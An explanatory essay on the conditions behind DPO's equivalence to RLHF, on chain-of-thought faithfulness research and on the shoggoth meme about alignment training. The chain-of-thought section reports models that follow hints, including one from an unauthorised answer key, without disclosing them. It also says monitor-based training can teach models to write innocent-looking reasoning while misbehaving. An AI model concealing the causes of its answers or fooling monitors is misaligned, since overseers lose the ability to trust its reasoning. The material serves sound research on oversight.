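Readers need to know where the conditions enter DPO's argument to tell whether a summary has dropped one. The argument starts from the problem that RLHF tries to solve and rearranges it until no separate reward model is left.

### From the RLHF problem to the DPO loss

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the language model writes answer y, let π_ref(y) be the reference policy's probability for the same answer, and let r(y) be the reward. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

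average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Both averages are over answers that the model generates. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference policy. It is zero if the model and the reference policy give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. β, which must be above zero, sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

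If the model can take any probabilities at all, the best choice is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Each answer starts with its probability under the reference policy, and the reward scales that up or down. Z is the sum of these scaled probabilities over every possible answer, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove the formula by rewriting the quantity that RLHF maximises as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π, the model being trained, and π_opt. Z doesn't depend on π, so the quantity is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π and π_opt are identical.

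A small β gives the reward a lot of influence. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, β = 1 multiplies its odds against the other answer by about 2.7, while β = 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

Developers can't use the formula directly, because Z has a term for every possible answer. Solving for the reward puts Z in a term of its own:

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

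The next step needs an assumption about people. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every answer a hidden score and sets

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the difference between the scores counts, and β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. This leaves a formula for people's choices that contains two language models and no separate reward model. If s(y) stands for β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), the DPO loss for one comparison is

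loss = −log σ(s(chosen answer) − s(rejected answer))

Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. Each step makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones and gives the most weight to pairs that s currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, which just raised one probability and lowered the other, the model's summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when" repeated.

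### What "secretly a reward model" gets right

A developer can calculate s(y), a score for any answer, from the two language models without training anything else. Researchers call this score the implicit reward. According to the theorem behind the subtitle, each reward function has exactly one language model whose implicit reward matches it, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

That leftover term limits what the score means. Suppose one reward function gives two answers to a prompt scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 103 and 101. Both predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal model, so comparisons can't distinguish them. A developer can use the implicit reward to rank answers to the same prompt, but not to determine whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, or whether the best answer in a set is any good. An ordinary reward model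 trained on comparisons has the same limitation.

The score also depends on the reference policy, which the subtitle leaves out. At the start of DPO training, the model and the reference policy are usually identical, so the log of the ratio of their probabilities is zero for every answer, and the implicit reward model gives every answer the same score.

With training, a language model can judge answers well, as DPO's subtitle suggests, even when it can't produce them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the model's implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the model never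 wrote a correct route itself. A developer who finds that a model's implicit reward is accurate therefore still has to test what the model writes.

### Which claim needs which condition

The theorem about expressing rewards requires only that β be positive, that the reference policy give every answer some probability, and that the language model be free to take whatever probabilities the reward implies. Ordinary language models meet the second condition because they give every possible next word at least a tiny probability. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is very small, so a model can meet the condition and still give unreliable scores.

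The claim that DPO reaches the same result as RLHF needs more:

- People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. If most people prefer a short answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a funny one, and the funny one to the short one, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.
- The actual network must be able to represent the optimal model. In the appendix, Rafailov and colleagues assume "a general non-parametric policy class", which means that training can set the probability of each answer independently. A real network's parameters affect many answers at once.
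- The data must contain enough comparisons, across enough answers, to show how often people prefer one answer to another.
- Training must actually reach the minimum of the loss.

In their introduction, Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". More exactly, DPO minimises a different function that has the same best solution when these conditions hold. If training stops early or one of the conditions fails, DPO and RLHF can produce different models.

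### One label for each pair

The third condition often fails in a simple way. If many people compare the same two answers and 73% choose the first, the DPO loss has its minimum where the scores differ by 1. A larger gap would make the model too confident about the 27% who disagreed. But many datasets have only one label for each pair, and then nothing in the data counts against a larger gap:

| Gap between the two scores | Loss for the pair |
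|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

Unless the labels contradict one another, a flexible enough model can always lower DPO's loss by widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Continuing to lower the loss would drive the rejected answer's probability towards zero relative to the chosen one's, whatever value of β the developer picked to keep the model near the reference policy.

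Azar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, within months of the DPO paper. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, they argued that removing the separate reward model also removes an important restraint on training, so a model trained with DPO may end up always giving the same answer. In theory, a separate reward model has the same weakness, because developers train it with the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same labels. Azar and colleagues' point was that in practice the reward model fits the labels less perfectly.

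They proposed an alternative called IPO, which doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. According to the formula in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its loss for a pair is

(s(chosen answer) − s(rejected answer) − 1/2)²

This loss is lowest when the scores differ by one half, and any wider gap raises it. The same survey mentions a small artificial experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

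Because the loss has no minimum, it keeps pushing the model toward an extreme, but developers usually stop training long before the model gets there. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues described below, for example, DPO training went through the data only twice. A developer who trains for longer has no mathematical guarantee that the model won't drift.

The DPO loss also depends only on how the two answers compare. Suppose the chosen answer's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, while the rejected answer's falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The loss improves, although the model is now less likely to write the answer people wanted. The lost probability goes to other answers, which people may never have compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which Tajwar and colleagues observed this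 kind of fall in the probability of chosen answers.

### How well the implicit reward judges unfamiliar answers

Rafailov and colleagues ended their paper by asking how DPO would generalise beyond its training data compared with a separate reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) took up part of that question in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained DPO's implicit reward model and a separate one on the same comparisons, using three language models with two to seven billion parameters, and checked how often each ranked the preferred answer higher.

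On data like the training set, the implicit reward and the separate reward model did about equally well, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the separate model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five such changes of data, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. These losses are modest, and the models are now old and small. The two kinds of training also differed in learning rate and number of passes through the data, which may explain some of the gap.

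The difference carried over to the finished models. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new answers, then ran further rounds of DPO on those labels. After two rounds, the model trained on the separate reward model's labels beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the model trained on the implicit reward's labels. This result matters less to a developer who runs DPO once and never uses the implicit reward to label anything.

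Razin and colleagues removed most of the differences in training by giving both reward models the same data, loss function and starting language model, and found a more specific weakness. The separate reward model calculated its score from the network's internal summary of the whole answer, whereas the implicit reward came from the probabilities of the exact words. In one experiment, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both models ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing, so training had led it to rank almost all the paraphrased pairs in the wrong order.

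This can happen because the probabilities of all possible openings add up to one. If training raises the probability of beginning an answer with "Yes", the combined probability of other openings, such as "Certainly", has to fall. An answer with the same meaning can therefore get a lower score than before.

That experiment was deliberately simple, with only four answers of each kind. In more realistic tests with six models, the implicit reward again did worse than the separate reward model when the researchers paraphrased answers or translated them into French or Spanish. But when they moved from general chat to mathematics or programming, it did as well or better. Lin and colleagues, however, found that the separate reward model did better when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. The implicit reward therefore seems sensitive to changes of wording, but its record on new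 subjects is mixed.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which doesn't cover what training finds from a limited set of comparisons.

### When DPO and RLHF give different models

Even with unlimited data, DPO and RLHF can produce different models if the network can't represent the optimal one. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the nearest reward function the network can express, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which comparisons the developers collected. If the network can express the true reward, DPO recovers it and produces the same model as RLHF.

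Their example has three possible answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The model starts by giving each answer a probability of one third and has one adjustable parameter. Raising this parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises the parameter, which also makes the best answer less likely.

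With β = 10, the three probabilities become about 37%, 30% and 33%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.97, so the model is slightly worse than before training. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower the parameter instead, giving about 32%, 35% and 33% and an average reward of 2.02.

The effect is small here because a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. The example is also unrealistic, since its model has only one parameter. It proves that DPO can make a model worse even with perfect data, but not that this is common. Gopalan and colleagues argue that real networks are usually in a similar position, since they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. They also tested a modified method, AuxDPO, which agreed with people's preferences on new comparisons more often than DPO did. This fits their diagnosis, but AuxDPO may have done better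 for other reasons.

RLHF has its own version of the problem, because a separate reward model can be too limited as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method wins in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect training:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the optimum | Same result | DPO does at least as well |
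| Language model is too limited | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

"DPO is equivalent to RLHF" is therefore true in one case in the table, and "RLHF is better than DPO" is no more reliable as a general rule. The case where only the reward model is too limited is realistic, since Shi and colleagues mention a well-known project that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model.

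Limited data can favour RLHF even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues constructed a task where the true reward depends on only k out of d possible features of an answer. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while the reward model in RLHF can bring its error down to about (k log d)/n. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter and there are 100,000 comparisons, these expressions come to 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. But getting the smaller figure requires fitting the reward model by an explicit search for a solution with few features. A more practical way of favouring such solutions gives the square root of the same expression, about 0.03, which reduces RLHF's advantage from a factor of about 100 to about 3. The result shows that a separate reward model can help when the reward is simple, but it doesn't show how simple people's actual preferences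 are.

### A disputed condition

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF if and only if RLHF's optimal model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data. They call this an overlooked assumption in the derivation of DPO. Neither of the analyses above includes this condition.

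A single pair of answers is enough to check the claim. Let L be the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's. L is positive if the model is more likely to write the preferred answer and negative if it is more likely to write the rejected one. From the formula for RLHF's optimum,

L at the optimum = L of the reference policy + (reward gap / β)

Suppose β is 0.1, the reward gap is 1, and the reference policy's L is −12, which makes the rejected answer about 160,000 times as likely as the preferred one. At RLHF's optimum, L is −12 + 1/0.1 = −2. The rejected answer is still about seven times as likely, so the pair violates Yang and colleagues' condition, and DPO should reach a different policy from RLHF's.

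With unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, it doesn't. A reward gap of 1 means that people choose the preferred answer 73.1% of the time and the other one 26.9% of the time. The average DPO loss is

−0.731 × log σ(u) − 0.269 × log σ(−u), where u = 0.1 × (L + 12)

This is smallest when σ(u) equals 0.731, which requires u = 1 and therefore L = −2. DPO and RLHF agree exactly, and the calculation would work the same way for any starting value of L. Gopalan and colleagues' result for a reward that the network can express also holds whichever answer the optimal model favours, as does Shi and colleagues' result for the first corner of their table.

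The problem is in the "only if" half of the proof. Yang and colleagues take RLHF's optimum, raise L a little, and show that the DPO loss falls. It does fall if every copy of the pair has the same label, because the loss then has no finite minimum. But with those labels, it also falls when their condition holds. If the reference policy's L were 0, RLHF's optimum would be 10, and raising L to 11 would still lower the loss. The argument would therefore imply that the two methods never agree, but the "if" half of the proof relies on Bradley–Terry data to show that they sometimes do.

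In a clarification in their appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the derivation of DPO is valid whichever answer the optimal model favours, and say that DPO's optimum lies at infinity. But a later proof in the same appendix puts the optimum at the reference policy's L plus the reward gap divided by β, which is −2 in this example.

Some of the paper's claims hold in a weaker form. DPO and RLHF differ when each pair has a single label, but the cause is the missing minimum, not the proposed condition. In that case, DPO trained for long enough would push L above zero and make the preferred answer the more likely one, whereas RLHF with the true reward would stop at L = −2.

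Yang and colleagues also warn that training can stall before L reaches zero, because the gradient shrinks as the model moves away from the reference policy. The gradient is proportional to a weight that starts at 0.5. If L starts at −12 for a pair, the weight is still 0.23 when L reaches zero, which hardly impedes training. If L starts at −47, the weight falls to 0.009. Such starting values may be common, since the standard deviation of L was 46.7 in the data they examined. Slow training is a practical concern, but RLHF's own optimum also lies in the region where they say DPO gets stuck, between the reference policy's L and zero.

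Yang and colleagues' most useful point is about what developers should want from a model trained on human preferences. Neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees that the model will be more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one, though someone might reasonably expect it to be. This is because both methods allow a strongly biased reference policy to outweigh the reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this about RLHF, but call its result the correct trade-off between the reward and the penalty. Their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term that directly favours the preferred answer. CPO solves a different problem from RLHF's, so its advantages don't show that DPO failed to solve RLHF's problem.

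They found that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset violated their condition, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β at 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged 0.20, which implies an average gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose the preferred answer only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably not on the scale that the formula requires. Correcting the scale might not reduce the share of violations very much. If L follows a bell curve, an average gap of 1 would still leave roughly 37% of the pairs in violation. Length may explain some of these cases, because every extra word lowers an answer's total probability, and a longer answer can start out much less probable than a shorter one however good it is.

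CPO did better than DPO in their experiments. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, CPO won 32.6% of its comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The difference was larger when the researchers deliberately spoiled the reference policy by training it on rejected answers. With a fifth of the data used in this way, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on another benchmark was 27.6% and DPO's was 17.2%. These results are a good reason to check the reference policy before using DPO. But the main comparison did not include RLHF with a separate reward model, so the experiments can't show whether DPO and RLHF give different results.

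### How explainers present the result

A small sample of five introductions to DPO gives some idea of how these conditions reach people who don't work through the proofs. The five are a survey article, two textbooks, a video and the sample code in the DPO paper's appendix.

| Introduction | Conditions or limits it gives | How it relates DPO to RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) | Derives the loss from a formula for preferences and a reference policy | A simpler alternative without a separate reward model |
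| Xiao and Zhu | Treat the reward model and reference policy as fixed in the derivation | A simpler way to achieve "human preference alignment" |
| *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) | DPO can learn only from preference data | Starts from RLHF's problem and optimises the preferences directly |
| The 2024 video *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) explained* | Presents the formula for preferences as a modelling choice | RLHF's training problem has an "exact solution" |
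| Sample code by Rafailov and colleagues | Requires the reference policy's probabilities and a value for β | Describes β as the strength of the KL penalty |

None of these descriptions is as strong as Papernotes' unconditional claim of a mathematical proof. The survey and the textbooks mostly present DPO, correctly, as a simpler procedure. Five examples, with no measure of how many people learn from each, can't show what explainers usually say.

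Two phrases in the survey would still mislead a reader who took them literally. It says that minimising the loss will "directly train the policy to satisfy human preferences". In the example with L at −12, a model that minimises the loss perfectly is still about seven times as likely to write the answer that most people rejected. It also says that the reference policy builds the KL constraint into the loss. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, the minimum respects that constraint, but with one label for each pair, the loss keeps rewarding movement away from the reference policy. The comment about β in the sample code could mislead readers in the same way.

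*Reinforcement Learning* mentions a different kind of limit. DPO needs pairs of answers with a preference between them, while other methods can train a model on any reward, including an automatic check of whether a mathematical answer is correct. For that reason, a team could find DPO unsuitable even if it satisfied every condition of the theorem.

The sample code makes one condition clearer than the paper's subtitle does. Its function requires the reference policy's probabilities as an input, so a programmer can't compute rewards without supplying this second set of probabilities. But the function runs whether or not the conditions about the Bradley–Terry model and the number of labels for each pair hold, so using it doesn't alert the programmer to them.

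## Chain of thought read as an explanation of the model

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce this text by showing them a few worked examples before each problem. With eight examples, Google's PaLM model set a new record on a test of maths word problems.

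The title of Wei and colleagues' paper states that chain-of-thought prompting elicits reasoning. In the discussion, however, they write that imitating human thought "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", and leave that question open. LaCroix and colleagues cite this gap as a case of strategic polysemy.

People who want to oversee AI systems have more reason to care about another claim in the 2022 paper, that the chain of thought is "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" and suggests how the model "might have arrived" at an answer. Wei and colleagues add in brackets that nobody can yet fully describe the computations behind an answer. A reader who remembers the phrase "interpretable window" but forgets the "might" and the bracketed caveat could conclude that reading the chain of thought is the same as reading the model's reasons.

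Some of the paper's experiments show that the chain of thought contributes to the answer. When models wrote a row of dots instead, or wrote the chain of thought only after the answer, they were about as accurate as when they gave only the answer. But a chain of thought can contribute to an answer and still leave out other influences on it.

### Four requirements for a faithful explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) divides it into four requirements and illustrates them with a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. In a second version, the prompt also contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model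 writes the same steps, ends with 32 and never mentions the hint.

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step should be able to change the answer. If the model would still answer 32 after its text gave the third side as 14 cm, that step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer must come from the stated reasoning. Here it comes from the hint.
- **Completeness:** the text must disclose every important cause of the answer, though not every internal computation. This text leaves out the hint.
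- **Soundness:** the steps must follow standards such as logic and arithmetic, and 5 + 12 + 13 is not 32.

Barez and colleagues call the four requirements jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second statement is more convincing. If a model actually adds numbers wrongly and writes down its mistake, the text faithfully records its poor reasoning.

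Readers can catch some failures by checking the text, but others can't be found that way. For example, a model may wrongly calculate a side as 16 and then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, which a careful reader can spot. But when researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation is coherent and the method works, so only someone who looked inside the model could tell that the explanation was incomplete.

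### How often models mention a hint

The usual test of faithfulness puts the triangle example into practice. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the text mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

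Chen and colleagues published the best-known results in May 2025. The rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

More recent figures are higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and collected 10,276 switches. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the provider may have updated the model, so the higher figure doesn't mean DeepSeek-R1 had improved since Chen and colleagues tested it.

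How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 35.5% of hints presented as their own answer from an earlier conversation, 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor, and 79.4% of those that came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

Even for the same texts, the result depends on who or what does the judging. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to all 10,276 cases. One searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". Another did the same search and passed any text without a match to a panel of three language models. The last asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. Chua and Evans, whose work Barez and colleagues cite, had earlier found yet another rate for DeepSeek-R1:

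| Test | DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, phrase search | 91.6% |
| Young, phrase search and panel | 94.8% |

A text might mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgement, but Claude might not. For the professor hints, the phrase search and panel together gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3%, compared with Claude's 53.9%. The ranking of the 12 models also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first according to the panel method and seventh according to Claude. Young didn't compare any of the methods with human judgements, so it is unclear which is most accurate.

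The claim "DeepSeek-R1 is 39% faithful" therefore also needs to include the type of hint and the method of judging. Without them, a reader can't compare the figure with one from another study.

People who see only a model's final answer learn even less about what influenced it. In a rough keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but a model that kept its final answer brief would produce the same pattern.

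### What a missing hint proves

A model that switches to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint has left out an important cause, but its chain of thought may still have helped produce the answer. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that an early experiment of this type mainly ruled out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought.

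Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network carries out many computations at once, so any readable account has to leave things out. They repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then replaced the failed ones with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. In those cases, the chain of thought had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

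In another experiment, the researchers took a text that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that didn't mention the hint. They gave this text back to the model with the original question and no hint. For hints that cited a professor, the hinted answer became more likely for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the hint had acted partly through the text.

This is good evidence that the text affects the model's answer. It is weaker evidence that the text gives the model's original reasons, since a well-written argument for a wrong answer could push the model towards that answer even if something else had prompted the argument. A reader of the text would still not know about the hint. The explanation fails on completeness by Barez and colleagues' definition, so the dispute is partly about what "faithful" should mean.

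Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many texts for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model given the professor hint, this rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples. They interpret the rise as a sign that the model could report the hint but usually had too little room to do so. But repeated sampling alone can produce a large increase. If each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 texts would be 89%.

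A model that omits the hint 87% of the time could therefore score almost 90%, even though someone reading only one of its chains of thought would probably not learn about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the score hardly rose for two other kinds of hint, but that would also happen if the models mentioned those hints very rarely.

Their automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of all the texts that did. The researchers repeated the dots test on texts with no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

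### When the model needs the text

Most hint tests use hints so simple that a model can get the answer from them without writing anything down. The evaluation organisation METR tested harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025; CoT means chain of thought). In one of its 131 clues, a donkey eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight, and the answer to the main problem is four more than the original length. A model that can't work this out in one step has to write down some of its reasoning.

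METR paired the clues with maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Among 21,272 chains of thought where the model had to write out its reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly hid what it was doing.

That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a chain of thought passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed all the main steps in working it out. A model that wrote out the clue's arithmetic but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

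The relaxed standard may be enough for monitoring. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem and the first model's chain of thought and answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases with a clue and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well when the clue was so easy that the first model didn't need to write about it.

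These rates look less impressive if the behaviour is rare. If a model cheated on one task in 1,000, a monitor with these rates would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case. The test may have been easier than real monitoring, because the cases with clues used problems the model couldn't solve, while those without clues used problems it had solved at least once. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues often enough to study.

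Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being a full explanation, since a monitor only needs some sign of bad behaviour. But training a model against such a monitor can teach it to write innocent-looking text while still misbehaving.

### Finding the steps that matter

Many researchers also try to work out which parts of a chain of thought led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text contains enough information to do this. They cut off a model's text before and after each step, had the model finish it about 50 times from each point, and calculated

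importance of a step = chance of the same final answer with the step − chance without it

In one geometry solution, the model suggested twice that it might have made an error, and the two remarks look equally important in the text. The first, about the problem setup, made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second, about the position of a point, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

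Important steps were rare. For the main model in the study, only about 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Other language models were poor at picking them out, although larger ones did better. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better of these models considered most important, 55% to 60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. The importance estimates contain random error, so even a perfect judge would have scored only about 61% and 72%, respectively.

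A step with a low importance score can still be correct and useful. If a model is certain to evaluate part of a logical formula correctly, writing that part down won't change its chance of success, even though the answer depends on it. The study also mainly covered one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, working on maths problems, and had no human judges. Still, its results give reason to doubt that people can identify the step where a model made its breakthrough by reading a correct solution.

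### What 1,000 papers claim

To find out how often researchers rely on chain of thought as an explanation, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers with a term such as "chain-of-thought" in their abstracts. The papers date from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted them into five levels:

| Level | How the paper's authors treat chain of thought | Share of papers |
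|---|---|---|
| 0 | They do not claim that it makes a model interpretable | 63.1%, together with level 1 |
| 1 | They call it interpretable only in passing | |
| 2 | They show it to people as an explanation, but their main work does not rely on this | 15.2% |
| 3 | Their method relies on it as an account of the model's computation | 18.6% |
| 4 | Their argument about safety or deployment relies on it | 3.1% |

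Papers at the two highest levels make up 21.7%. Barez and colleagues say the central claims of these papers would fail if the chain of thought did not reflect the model's computation. An example is a paper whose method diagnoses a model's errors by reading its chain of thought.

GPT-4o received only excerpts from each paper, up to 12,000 characters in total, including the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, and passages around words related to interpretability. A paper with no such words was automatically assigned level 0. GPT-4o was instructed to identify which claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation.

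As a check, the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two classifications were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers. That measure is lenient because it counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, even though the 21.7% figure depends on the boundary between them. GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the human annotator placed lower, nine of them at level 0. If the sample resembled the full collection, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, so the annotator rejected nearly half. Unless GPT-4o also missed many papers that belonged there, a human count would be well below 21.7%, perhaps nearer 12%.

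Most of the disagreements involved papers that used chains of thought inside a method, for example as a source of rewards in training, without claiming that the chains explain the model. GPT-4o's instructions listed "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example of level 3. But a team can reward correct steps because this improves the model's answers, without assuming that the steps describe the model's internal computation.

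Chain of thought had a larger role in some high-stakes fields. Fourteen of 35 medical papers (40%) were in the top two levels, as were 14 of 37 on autonomous robots (38%) and three of 13 on law and finance (23%). These groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the medical figure runs from about 26% to 56%. The figure for law and finance barely differs from the overall share.

The numbers also changed a good deal when the team revised its method. In Barez and colleagues' first version, from July 2025, 244 of 1,000 papers treated chain of thought as a way to interpret models. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 (63%) did so, compared with 38% in the later count.

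Barez and colleagues found no decline in the top two levels over time, even though warnings about unfaithful text had been available since 2023. But their collection ended only a month after Chen and colleagues published the 25% and 39% figures, and before Barez and colleagues released the first version of their own paper. It therefore can't show whether either paper changed what researchers claim.

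### From a printed claim to a belief

A claim in a paper is only indirect evidence of what the researchers believe. Some may call a system "interpretable" because reviewers like the word, while knowing that the chain of thought could be incomplete. Others may believe the claim without stating it. Papers at level 3 are better evidence than those at level 1, because the researchers built something that seems to depend on the claim. But a method can work for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, and they may have adopted it because it scored well.

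The count doesn't show where the belief came from either. Some authors may have taken it from the "interpretable window" in the 2022 paper. Others could have formed it by reading a few chains of thought, which look like a person's written reasoning and often make sense.

Specialists in interpretability seem to rely less on chain of thought. Barez and colleagues examined 276 papers that made interpretability a central goal. Chain of thought played no part in 165 of them (60%). It was a component of the proposed method in 81 and the means of interpretation in only 20.

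Readers can also take the criticism too far. METR wrote in 2025 that people often use results about unfaithfulness to conclude that chains of thought are useless for analysing and monitoring AI, though it didn't say how many do. The title "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" could encourage that conclusion. But in the paper, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without further checks, and they recommend continuing to use it for communication and monitoring.

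## Alignment training pictured as a mask or thin layer

Two popular accounts of alignment training have no theorem behind them, unlike the DPO paper's subtitle, which a reader can check against one. The first is a drawing of a tentacled monster with a smiley-face mask, and the second is a hypothesis that alignment training only teaches a pretrained model how to present what it already knows.

### The shoggoth drawing

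In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, shoggoths are shapeless creatures that an ancient civilisation bred as servants and that later rebelled. On 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two shoggoths, one labelled "GPT-3" and the other labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wearing a small smiley-face mask. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Tetraspace was replying to someone who had written that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to be understandable.

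According to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace wanted a recognisable symbol for "something inhuman and incomprehensible". The meme was meant to show that people don't understand these models, and that RLHF makes them more pleasant to use but no better understood. But the meme's two creatures are identical except for the mask, so a viewer could easily conclude that RLHF leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

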